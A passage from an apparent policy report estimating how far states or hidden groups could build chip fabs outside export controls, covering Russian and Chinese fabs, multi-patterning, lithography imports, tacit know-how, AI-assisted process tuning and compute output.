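For everything else, Russian fabs depend on imports and on what they already have. At least 43% of the machines in the wafer fabs of Element, Mikron's parent company, date from before 1990 and another 15% from the 1990s, according to a company presentation described in CNews' *В главном микроэлектронном холдинге страны 60% оборудования старше 25 лет* (2026). Only 4% date from 2020 or later. Element replies that a machine's age reflects the process it serves, not its condition, and that nobody mass-produces new equipment for its oldest lines. CNews reports that sanctions have cut off parts and service and that the resulting wear lowers yield, but neither CNews nor Element gives a yield figure.

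Some parts and machines still reach Russia. Russian importers bought spares for old ASML machines through Chinese intermediaries at least 170 times between February 2022 and December 2023, according to The Moscow Times (2024). An Element subsidiary has imported more than 100 machines and now sells Chinese equipment to other Russian companies, Dexter reports.

Russia depends even more heavily on foreign materials. Its electronics makers get 84% of their materials from domestic producers, but those producers make 90% of them from foreign raw materials, according to CNews' *Российская микроэлектроника на 84% перешла на отечественные материалы* (2026). Only about 8% (0.84 × 0.10) are Russian from start to finish. These figures cover all electronics, not just chips. Supply is the weakest part of Russia's effort and depends mainly on China continuing to sell.

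Secrecy has failed here too. NM-Tech has disclosed almost nothing about its projects since 2022. But it borrowed against its equipment, and CNews found hundreds of items, including two ASML lithography machines, in a public register of pledged property. Trade also leaves records, and the Dutch newspaper Trouw found the ASML spare parts in Russian customs data.

### What two state programs can show

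Both programs look like failures largely because their governments wanted competitive industries. A small secret program could accept very high costs. At 566 marks each, 5,000 of East Germany's memory chips would have cost about 2.8 million marks, or roughly DM 800,000 at the exchange rate Zatlin's prices imply. That is less than a ten-thousandth of what the state spent on microelectronics, though it excludes the cost of building the plant. At Motorola's 1974 yield, three wafers from a Russian fab would supply nearly 5,000 controllers. A state that wants only about 5,000 chips could make them with technology both countries had.

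The cases are much weaker evidence about private groups than about states. East Germany had thousands of trained workers and a secret police force to do its buying, and Russia inherited fabs, engineers and a lithography industry from the Soviet Union. A company or criminal network would start without any of these and could not rely on a government to protect its smugglers.

The East German and Russian cases are also weak evidence about hidden fabs, because neither state hid its industry. Honecker received his chip in public, and Russian ministers announce new machines at conferences. The leaks were mostly about purchases and loans, and a small plant would need fewer of both. Any secret program that stayed secret would also be missing from the historical record.

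The evidence is more discouraging for accelerators, which need the advanced processes and high yields that East Germany failed to achieve and Russia is still far from having. Intel's 90 nm Pentium 4 of 2004 fit 125 million transistors into 112 square millimeters. An 800-square-millimeter chip of that density would have about 900 million transistors, roughly a ninetieth as many as an H100.

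## What does China's advanced chip production show?

China probably makes hundreds of thousands of AI accelerators a year without EUV machines, which export controls have kept out of the country since 2019. Its largest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), prints them with older immersion DUV machines, nearly all from ASML. China's output shows what a rich state can do with foreign tools bought before the rules tightened or through gaps in them. It is much weaker evidence of what a state could do if it had to build its own tools, which China has only begun to do.

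### Printing lines too fine for the machine

An immersion DUV machine can print lines about 40 nm wide with gaps of the same width, so the pattern repeats every 80 nm. TSMC's first 7 nm process, which entered production in 2018, needed metal wires that repeat every 40 nm. SMIC, like TSMC before it, makes such wires without EUV by *multi-patterning*, which prints one fine layer in several coarser steps.

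The simplest method splits the wires between two masks:

1. The machine prints every second wire, so the wires on the first mask are 80 nm apart.
2. The fab etches this pattern into a hard film under the resist, which preserves it.
3. The fab applies fresh resist, and the machine prints the remaining wires from a second mask, halfway between the first set.
4. A second etch adds them to the same film, which now has a wire every 40 nm.

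The two exposures have to line up. ASML's best immersion machine has an alignment (or overlay) error of 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. If the wires and gaps are each meant to be 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 2.5 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 17.5 and 22.5 nm, which is tolerable. In December 2025 the Chinese government ordered a less advanced machine from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the country's oldest lithography company. That machine's specified error is 15 nm, which would leave gaps of 5 and 35 nm, and many wires would probably touch.

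A second method avoids this problem by making both sets of lines from one exposure:

1. The machine prints temporary ridges every 80 nm, and the fab trims them to a width of 20 nm.
2. The fab coats the ridges evenly with a film 20 nm thick.
3. Etching straight down removes the film from the tops of the ridges and the floor between them, but leaves it on the sides.
4. The fab dissolves the ridges. Each one leaves two thin walls, so there is now a wall every 40 nm.
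5. Another exposure, with a "cut" mask, marks where to break the lines so that they form a circuit.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 on the walls doubles the number of lines again. Fortune (2026) reports that Huawei, which designs many of SMIC's most advanced chips, has filed patents on this fourfold version. The method has its own errors. If a ridge is 2 nm too wide, the gaps alternate between 22 and 18 nm. It also produces only parallel lines, and the cuts that divide them may be so close together that they need several masks.

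### What the extra steps cost

If a chip has ten fine layers and each takes three exposures instead of one, each wafer goes through the lithography machines 30 times for those layers instead of 10. If those machines limit output, the fab finishes only a third as many wafers. This matters more to China than to TSMC because China cannot freely buy more machines. Each extra exposure also needs its own coating, etching, cleaning and inspection.

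Yield falls too. If each of the 20 additional passes adds 0.005 fatal defects per square centimeter, they add 0.1 in total. By the formula used earlier for random defects, the share of chips that survive these additional defects is

- controller of 0.1 cm²: exp(−0.1 × 0.1) = 99%
- phone processor of 1 cm²: exp(−1 × 0.1) = 90%
- accelerator of 8 cm²: exp(−8 × 0.1) = 45%

The defect rate is an assumption, but it illustrates why multi-patterning is worst for accelerators. TrendForce (2025) judges that the high costs and low yields become increasingly hard to sustain below 7 nm. A government willing to pay can go somewhat further, because no physical limit stops production at that point.

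### From N+2 to the Kirin 9030

In 2023, N+2 became SMIC's first process of this kind to reach volume production. Grunewald and Phenicie place it in the 7 nm class, which TSMC reached in 2018, Samsung in 2019 and Intel in 2021. SMIC used N+2 to make the processor in a Huawei phone that surprised American officials in 2023, and later to make the Ascend 910B, Huawei's AI accelerator.

SMIC uses N+2's successor, N+3, to make the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that Huawei introduced in late 2025. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports on a teardown, in which engineers open a chip and examine its layers. They found that SMIC had again packed its circuits more densely, but that the chip was still significantly less efficient than those of SMIC's global peers. The research firm TechInsights had concluded in December 2025 that N+3 was denser than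 N+2 but much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

The estimate of SMIC's lag behind TSMC depends on whether N+3 counts as a 7 nm or a 5 nm process. If it is 7 nm, as Lee classifies it, SMIC was still in a class that TSMC had reached seven years earlier. If it is 5 nm, the gap was about five years, the same as in 2023. The physical evidence favors the longer gap.

Less efficient chips drain a phone's battery faster, but in a data center they mainly increase the electricity bill, and China has plenty of power. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) notes that China could convert multi-gigawatt substations at aluminum mills to supply data centers in under six months. China is therefore limited more by the number of accelerators than by their efficiency.

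### How many accelerators China makes

Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes its yield. In January 2024 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, predicted that SMIC could not make such chips in commercially meaningful numbers without EUV, saying "The yield is going to kill you" (Fortune, 2024). By October, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reported that Huawei had put tens of thousands of wafers of its main AI chip through SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes. They described yields on large chips only as "rumored to be poor".

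The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from 20% a year earlier, and that Huawei was aiming for 60%, the industry norm. These figures are now old and came from unnamed sources. They are still useful for a rough calculation. About 80 chips of 665 square millimeters, roughly the size of the Ascend 910B's main die, fit on a 300 mm wafer, so

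10,000 wafers × 80 × 0.40 = 320,000 working dies

Huawei's later 910C combines two dies, so the same wafers would supply 160,000 of those.

Published estimates of output are of the same order. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Neither figure is a reliable count, because the first came from an official defending the controls and the second was a plan. TSMC also made some of the dies, which Huawei obtained through the Sophgo deception. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put that stock at more than two million dies in 2025. If that is right, the number of Ascend chips sold is a poor guide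 to how many SMIC can make.

Even the lowest of these estimates is eight times the 25,000 chips used to train GPT-4, although each Ascend chip is weaker than Nvidia's best. A rule requiring a safety check in every accelerator would therefore miss a very large number of chips if China did not adopt it.

### Foreign machines and linked buildings

China could not have made these chips with its own lithography machines. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024 (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*), and one immersion model capable of 7 nm work was still legally available to some Chinese fabs in June 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that China makes all its advanced chips, including those on N+3, on installed ASML machines. Fortune reported that China also used American tools to make the 2023 phone chip.

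SemiAnalysis has published the most detailed account of how restricted companies get such tools. Patel and colleagues found an automated overhead track carrying wafers between two SMIC buildings. One building was on the US government's Entity List, which restricts what companies can sell to it, while the other could import tools because it officially made only older chips. They argue the two buildings are effectively one fab. They also describe Pengjin, an unlisted company that was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips. Tools can also go to a warehouse first and then to any fab.

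SemiAnalysis estimates that the network of fabs linked to Huawei spent $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, which would have made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Two years earlier it had bought almost nothing. More than half of the equipment came from American companies.

The satellite images and corporate records are good evidence that the buildings are close together and the companies are connected. They do not show which tools processed which wafers. That has to be inferred, though a track between two cleanrooms has few uses besides moving wafers. The companies disguised who owned each plant and what it made, but they did not need to hide the plants from satellites, which would have been much harder. Their method would not work for a maker who also had to conceal the building.

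### China's own DUV machines

China is now trying to replace the ASML machines. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, is building immersion machines with teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a startup with ties to Huawei's suppliers. It plans to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, while ASML deploys around 130 in a typical year.

Reports conflict on whether the first five machines have left the factory. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on July 30 that Aishengna had delivered them. A Reuters article published a day earlier in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), said the deliveries were planned for later in the year. The number of machines is also uncertain. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive,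 with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026), the Financial Times reported in September that Yuliangsheng was due to produce 12 machines by the end of 2026. The reports name different companies and may be counting different machines.

The machine can print 28 nm-class features in one exposure and reach 7 nm with multi-patterning, though with more alignment problems and lower yield, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* reports that SMIC is already trying this. The Financial Times found that the tests so far involve less complex chips and that SMIC still relies on ASML. No one has published the machine's speed or alignment error, which would show whether it is good enough for 7 nm chips.

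Much of the machine is also foreign. It uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. Industry sources told the Financial Times that the lenses might come from secondhand dealers in China. Secondhand lenses may be enough for a dozen machines, but probably not for 100 a year. Other critical parts come from Japan. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for immersion machines, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

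In 2025 Chinese suppliers provided over 40% of the etching and film-deposition equipment that the country's fabs bought, but only 18% of the lithography equipment, and most of that was for older chips and packaging. Their overall share rose from about 10% to 35% in three years, according to Tom's Hardware.

### The secret EUV project

China's EUV work is at a much earlier stage. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, with help from engineers who had worked for Western companies. The team completed it in early 2025, partly with components from older ASML machines. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not made working chips. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older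 ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025), the government wants chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

There is no public sign that the prototype has made a chip since then. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that it had not yet exposed a wafer. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October that China was developing EUV lithography.

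The same month, the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that produces just over 15 watts and, by the company's account, has 90% Chinese components. The company expects commercialization to take another three to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's sources produce about 600 watts, and a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100. Besides low power, the other main challenge is long-term stability, according to Li (2026) in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*.

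Low power is a fatal flaw for a commercial fab but less of one for a small state program. A source 40 times weaker takes about 40 times as long to expose a wafer, or roughly 12 minutes instead of the 18 seconds of a machine that handles 200 wafers an hour. At a 45% yield, 25,000 large accelerators would require about 860 wafers. With 20 EUV layers each, the exposures would take

860 × 20 × 12 minutes ≈ 143 days

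on one machine, if it ran without stopping. The difficulty is everything else a machine needs, including nearly perfect mirrors, a stage that positions the wafer to within a nanometer or two, and enough stability to print the last wafer like the first.

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, suggests that China also makes such announcements to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Another Korean professor points out that state-funded projects have to show results to get more money.

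### Why deliveries now fit a forecast for the 2030s

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects Chinese immersion machines to reach large-scale commercial use at 7 nm in the mid-2030s, and EUV machines to do so at 5 nm in the late 2030s. Low and colleagues base these dates on how long the same work took elsewhere. One method measures how long the global industry needed from its first efforts to commercial production, then adds that time to the start of China's efforts. The other method matches China's best current machine to an old ASML model. They judge that the machine SMIC began testing in 2025 is similar to ASML's of 2007. ASML shipped a model capable of 7 nm work in 2015, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production in 2018, so the estimate for China is

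2025 + 8 = 2033 at the earliest, and 2025 + 11 = 2036 at the latest

| Milestone | Method | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV at 7 nm | Industry history | 2032 | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV at 7 nm | Matching machines | 2033 | 2036 |
| EUV at 5 nm | Industry history | 2038 | 2044 |
| EUV at 5 nm | Matching machines | 2037 | 2039 |

Delivering a few machines in 2026 is consistent with the forecast, which is for chips in commercial quantities. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes more than a decade before anyone used EUV for mass production. JP Morgan analysts likewise note that a handful of immersion tools is very different from tools that maintain their yield, alignment and speed over thousands of wafer runs.

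The deliveries might bring the date forward by a year. The Financial Times compared the Chinese machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, which Low and colleagues date to 2009. If China reached that stage in 2026, the same arithmetic gives 2032 to 2035.

The DUV forecast may still be too late. ASML took from 2007 to 2018 partly because chipmakers had to work through several generations before anyone needed 7 nm chips. SMIC already has a working 7 nm process, so a Chinese machine only has to match the ASML machines it replaces. The government can also order fabs to use it. The bank UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years but thinks EUV is unlikely within ten, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). High-volume production is an easier milestone, though, because a machine can sell in volume for 28 nm work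 before it is good enough for 7 nm.

The EUV forecast is better supported, since most of ASML's delay came from technical problems that China also has to solve. But China knows which approaches worked. For example, ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before switching to tin, and China can skip that step. Low and colleagues also list espionage, state funding and better AI as reasons the work could go faster. However, Chinese suppliers have far less experience than Zeiss or the German laser maker Trumpf, and a delay in one component can hold up the whole machine.

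A government that wanted only 25,000 accelerators could use machines that no business would buy, so it might get the accelerators years before the dates in the table.

### Did the controls fail?

There is a good case that the export controls failed. SMIC made 7 nm-class chips in volume four years after the Netherlands blocked China's first EUV purchase, and it now makes denser ones. Companies linked to Huawei bought billions of dollars' worth of foreign tools while the controls were in force. The controls also gave Chinese fabs a reason to buy from local toolmakers, which they had previously avoided. They certainly failed if the aim was to keep China from making AI accelerators at all.

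There is also strong evidence that the export controls have set China back lastingly. SMIC still has to rely on multi-patterning, which has low yields, while TSMC has moved on to 2 nm. Patel and colleagues, who documented the evasion, nevertheless concluded that the controls had slowed China and that its most advanced fabs would lose money without subsidies. They added that these subsidies were tiny compared with what China had spent on other industries, so financial losses alone are unlikely to stop the program.

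The effect of export controls on China's chip production is hard to measure because China was already behind before most of them existed. SMIC began making 14 nm chips in 2019, about four years after TSMC began its equivalent process, and was about five years behind TSMC at 7 nm. The controls may therefore have kept China from catching up more than they set it back, but nobody knows how far SMIC would have got with EUV machines.

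China's dependence on foreign suppliers also gives those suppliers' governments continuing leverage. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban the servicing of immersion machines already installed at SMIC and four other Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2024 that a much broader ban, covering all equipment with any American content and its servicing, could badly handicap existing fabs or even stop them from running within six months. That may underestimate China's ability to cope, since Russia has kept much older machines running with smuggled parts and Chinese fabs already use third-party engineers and gray-market spares. But 7 nm production tolerates far less wear and misalignment than any chip production in Russia.

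## How much does unwritten know-how hold back a new fab, and does AI change that?

East Germany bought advanced chipmaking machines but could not run them at a sensible cost, partly because a fab also needs unwritten know-how. Acquiring it usually takes months or years. The delay rarely stops a well-funded maker, and it is much shorter for a simple controller than for an accelerator. AI can reduce the number of experiments needed to tune a process step, but the remaining experiments still need machines, pure materials, measuring instruments and trial wafers.

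### Knowledge that does not fit in a document

The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of *tacit knowledge* in the mid-20th century and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell" (Dennis, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, in the CIA's journal, 2013). Most people who can ride a bicycle could not write instructions that would teach someone else. Explicit knowledge fits in a document or computer file, so people can copy, sell or steal it. Tacit knowledge usually passes from one person to another through practice, as in an apprenticeship.

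In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied several laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that none succeeded from written sources alone, and that the successful ones had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons, in an article that also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They argued that physicists understood the principle of the atomic bomb by early 1943 but greatly underestimated the work of building it. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, drawn up in 1942, had room for 43 people, but less than three years later its technical staff numbered around 3,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former members of weapons laboratories, who described relying on judgment they could not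 fully put into words. If nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for about two generations, that judgment might die out, and later engineers would have to reinvent it. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) includes this loss of skill among the things that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

The main objection is that people can reinvent the skill. Dennis judges that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons program, though it will make the program fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. The Soviet Union had plans of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still needed four years, but it spent much of that time building an entire nuclear industry. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that later programs have some advantages, since they know roughly how hard the task is, can learn related skills from civilian nuclear power, and might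 settle for a cruder weapon.

Know-how can also be built into a machine. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine to do it.

The objection is even stronger for older chips than for bombs. Ordinary plants around the world still make older chips, so many engineers with the skills are available to hire. Toolmakers also supply tested recipes with their machines and send staff to install them, although an embargoed or secret chipmaker would lose some of that help. Know-how at the leading edge is much more concentrated. TSMC has over 90% of its capacity and 87% of its 83,000 employees in Taiwan, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025).

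### Why a correct recipe can still fail

A recipe for a single etching step lists settings such as pressure, power, temperature and the flow of each gas. *Analytics-statistics mixed training and its fitness to semisupervised manufacturing* notes that an advanced chip needs hundreds of steps, with thousands of settings in total. The settings also affect one another. Eleven settings form 55 pairs, while 1,000 form almost 500,000, so nobody can test every combination, and engineers rely on experience to guess which ones matter.

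The same machine settings also give different results over time, because residue builds up on the walls of an etching chamber and parts wear down. An experienced engineer may recognize the pattern and know which part to clean or replace.

Even the best fabs can miss contaminated materials. On January 19, 2019, TSMC discovered that a batch of photoresist containing a foreign polymer had damaged wafers at one of its plants in Taiwan. It noticed the contamination only when yields fell. Scrapping the wafers cut that quarter's revenue by about $550 million, though TSMC expected to make up the lost production in the next quarter. According to AnandTech's *TSMC's Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident*, press reports put the number of affected wafers at 10,000 to 30,000, but TSMC never confirmed this.

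Such faults slow a fab down because they can appear long after their cause. A mistake in an early layer may go unnoticed until someone tests the finished transistors. An average chip takes about 12 weeks to make, so a fab that waited for finished chips before each correction would get only about four attempts a year. Fabs speed this up by running parts of the process on test wafers, but some faults show up only in a complete chip.

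A short process gives its maker far more chances to learn. Zeloof, who was self-taught, could make his first chip in about 12 hours and correct a mistake the next day. A 50-step controller process would take a careful lab longer, but probably only days or weeks. Know-how is therefore a smaller obstacle for controllers, and their looser tolerances reduce it further.

### Why Intel copies its own factories

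Intel owns its recipes and employs the people who wrote them, yet it does not rely on the recipes alone when it builds a new plant. By the 1990s it was using a method called Copy Exactly, in which a new plant copies everything that might affect the result, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. In a talk transcribed in STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), an Intel executive says that every factory has the same paint, tiles and air conditioning.

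Intel copies skills as well as equipment. China Daily (2006) reported that employees from around the world spent more than a year at a laboratory in Oregon, each learning a small part of the new process to take home.

Intel let each plant make its own improvements until it introduced Copy Exactly at 0.5 µm. *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998) uses Intel's experience at 1 µm to show that uncontrolled changes by engineers can limit output. At the next generation, 0.8 µm, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and matching yields took about a year. After the change to Copy Exactly, two new factories started up with the same yield as the development line.

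Copying also makes faults easier to trace, because the cause is probably one of the few remaining differences. When one process produced faulty metal lines, engineers traced the fault within a week to a typing error in a recipe. In another case, the length of a cooling hose, which few people would think to write down, had a catastrophic effect.

Intel could have saved money by sending documents instead of people, so its decision to send people is strong evidence that written recipes are incomplete. It doesn't show that outsiders cannot make chips, because Intel wanted a commercial yield from the first wafer. Someone making a few thousand controllers at 1 µm could accept the low yields that Intel spent a year correcting.

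### TSMC's move to Arizona

TSMC's first plant in Arizona shows how long it takes to move a process even when its owner cooperates fully. Construction began in April 2021, and TSMC planned to start making 4 nm chips in 2024, according to IET's *TSMC delays opening of Arizona chip plant*. In July 2023 it postponed production to 2025 because it could not find enough people skilled enough to install the equipment. *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers* (Gordon, 2023) reports that the company was seeking visas for about 500 Taiwanese engineers. TSMC also sent engineers to Taiwan for up to 18 months of training.

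TSMC's Arizona plant made its first trial wafers in April 2024. That October, the head of TSMC's US division said the plant's yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan (Hawkins 2024, *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan's in win for U.S. push*). Patel, Lee and Koch give two reasons to discount this. TSMC had already been mass-producing 4 nm chips in Taiwan for more than two years, so its engineers had worked out the best settings. Arizona's first chips were also mostly around 100 square millimeters, while a plant in Taiwan was making GPUs of nearly 800. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the simple yield formula gives 90% for the small chips and 45% for the large ones, so a difference in chip size could easily change yield by more than four points.

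TSMC's Arizona fab has also had trouble with materials. It buys its process gases from Linde, an outside company, whereas TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan. In 2025 a failure at Linde's facility sent impure gas into the fab and ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers. Patel and colleagues cite a report that the fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million, though the ruined wafers may not explain the whole drop.

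An earlier American plant, WaferTech in Washington State, did worse. TSMC decided to build it in 1996, and it took four years to get operations running normally. Even then, profit margins were 20 to 25% lower than in Taiwan on identical products.

In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that Arizona's key metrics were approaching those in Taiwan (Wang and Kuo, *Packaging and testing cluster expected to emerge as TSMC Arizona GigaFab expands*). By July the first plant was contributing to profits, and TSMC planned to start moving equipment into the second in the last quarter of the year (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). The second plant should begin mass production in the second half of 2027, instead of 2028 as previously planned (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026). Mass production would then start roughly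 a year after the first machines arrive. TSMC broke ground on a fifth plant on December 4 (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026).

The shortage of skilled workers delayed TSMC by about a year, even though it already had a working process and could bring in hundreds of its own engineers. Much of the shortage was among workers who install equipment, so a new maker needs experienced technicians as well as process experts. A maker without either would face a much longer delay.

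### Hiring people who already know

A company can also get tacit knowledge by hiring people who have it. Liang Mong-song helped develop several generations of TSMC's processes before leaving in 2009. He joined Samsung in 2011, and in early 2015 Samsung began mass-producing 14 nm chips, a few months before TSMC began mass-producing its equivalent. TSMC accused him of passing on trade secrets, and Taiwan's courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015.

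China's SMIC made Liang its co-chief executive in October 2017 and began volume production at 14 nm two years later. Liang submitted a resignation letter in December 2020, though he ended up staying. In it, he wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28 nm to 7 nm in about three years, work that he said normally takes at least ten.

It is hard to tell how much of this progress was due to Liang, because SMIC also had state funding, ASML's machines and those 2,000 engineers, and the letter is his own account. But the timing at both companies suggests that an expert can save years for a firm that already has the money, machines and staff. A group with no fab would gain much less, because one person cannot operate and maintain every kind of machine.

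### Engineers against algorithms

The best-known test of whether AI can replace this kind of experience is a game devised by Lam Research, an American company that makes etching machines. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes the game, in which the goal for both engineers and algorithms was to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon oxide at the lowest cost.

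Players etched the hole in a simulator, using recipes made up of 11 settings, such as pressure, power, temperature and gas flows. The simulator returned a picture of the hole's shape and six measurements, including its depth and its width at the top. Each recipe cost $1,000, plus $1,000 per batch of recipes, based on real costs. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

Six engineers with doctorates took part. The three senior engineers, who had more than seven years of experience, spent about half as much as the three juniors to make the same progress. The winner spent $105,000, which would pay for about 84 recipes at the engineers' average of four per batch.

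The three algorithms used *Bayesian optimization*, which builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. Each ran 100 times, starting with 32 random recipes and no prior information about etching. They beat the winning engineer in only 13 of 300 attempts. One attempt that the researchers let continue reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

Combining the engineer and the algorithm worked best. The winning engineer made the early, rough adjustments, then gave the algorithm the data and a narrower range for each setting. With the best algorithm and the best handover point, the median total cost was $52,000. An earlier handover gave the algorithm too little information, while a later one meant the engineer had already spent money on fine adjustments that the algorithm could make more cheaply.

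Narrowing the ranges raised a random recipe's chance of success 90-fold, to 0.27%. The narrower ranges are a short list of numbers, so this part of the engineer's advantage is easy to write down. Anyone who obtained the list, or an AI that could work it out from textbooks, would have part of the engineer's skill.

The game also suggests that the cost of experiments is not the main barrier to building a fab. Nearly half of a chip's steps use plasma. If a 1,000-step process had 500 such steps and tuning each one cost $105,000, the total would be

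500 × $105,000 ≈ $53 million

which is less than 0.3% of the $20 billion price of an advanced fab. The real total could be lower, because some steps can share a recipe, or higher, because changing one step can upset another.

The simulator did not include those interactions between steps. It also left out uncontrolled variation between wafers, machines and measuring instruments, which would have made the results hard to interpret. Engineers in a real fab spend much of their time on these problems, so the game probably understates the value of experience.

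### What newer AI can and cannot supply

The algorithms in Kanarik's game are now out of date. They had no built-in knowledge of plasma, whereas current language models contain most of what is in the textbooks. A model can suggest sensible starting ranges, list likely causes of a fault and choose the next experiment, so it can take over much of the early work that the game left to the engineer. Kanarik and colleagues expected that algorithms with more built-in knowledge would need less human guidance.

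Researchers have also improved the specialized methods. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) generates etching recipes from a few examples to meet targets for the same six measurements as in Kanarik's game. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for ways to cut a finished wafer into chips with a laser. Four of the seven researchers on the dicing paper work for ASM Pacific Technology, an equipment maker, which suggests that the industry is interested.

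Other work aims to reduce the number of measurements needed. *Analytics-statistics mixed training* added the predictions of a simple physics model to its training data for an etching problem, and the trained model's errors fell significantly. *AI4Plasma II* (2026) replaces a full plasma simulation with a faster trained model that still works when the gap between the electrodes changes. Such models could let a maker reject bad recipes before using up a wafer. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* proposes a system that would detect slow drift in a process and correct the settings as it happens.

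All this help from AI depends on physical equipment. An AI cannot find a 20 nm defect unless a microscope can resolve it, and it cannot make a furnace run faster. When yields fell at TSMC in 2019, a good model might have traced the problem to the resist sooner, but catching the bad batch beforehand would have required a chemical test. Even Lam's simulator relied on existing etching data and the company's own private measurements, which a newcomer would not have.

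AI helps established fabs more than new ones. An established fab's records of past wafers, faults and repairs contain some of what its engineers know but have never explained, and new staff could learn it from a model trained on those records. A state with several working fabs could use AI this way, but a hidden group starting from nothing would have only published knowledge and its own results. Published knowledge covers the 1 µm processes of the 1980s fairly well, but companies keep the details of a 7 nm process secret.

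Tuning one step is also very different from helping a beginner build a whole process. Three people with no process experience also played Kanarik's game, but on a simulator, and the study predates today's language models. The IIT Bombay club started when capable models were widely available and reportedly still had no complete transistor after most of a year, though that does not show how much AI helped. A proper test would compare two groups of beginners with the same equipment, only one group having AI, and count the weeks and wafers each needed to make a working transistor.

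## How much computing could an unregulated fab deliver?

A state-backed plant at 28 nm could deliver substantial computing for AI, but a garage or university cleanroom could not. In raw arithmetic throughput, a year's chips from the state plant would match roughly 18,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H100s, while a year's chips from the cleanroom would match less than a thousandth of one. These figures overstate how useful the older chips would be for AI, because large models also need fast memory and fast links between chips, and older designs are even weaker in those areas. Even a 1970s process can make a useful controller, however, because controllers need very little computing.

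### One formula for four makers

The computing that a fab adds in a year is

wafers × chips per wafer × yield × operations per second per chip

The last term needs a real chip as a starting point. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, describe Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a 28 nm accelerator that entered Google's data centers in 2015. It has 65,536 circuits that each multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result to a running total, which counts as two operations. At 700 megahertz, that comes to

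65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

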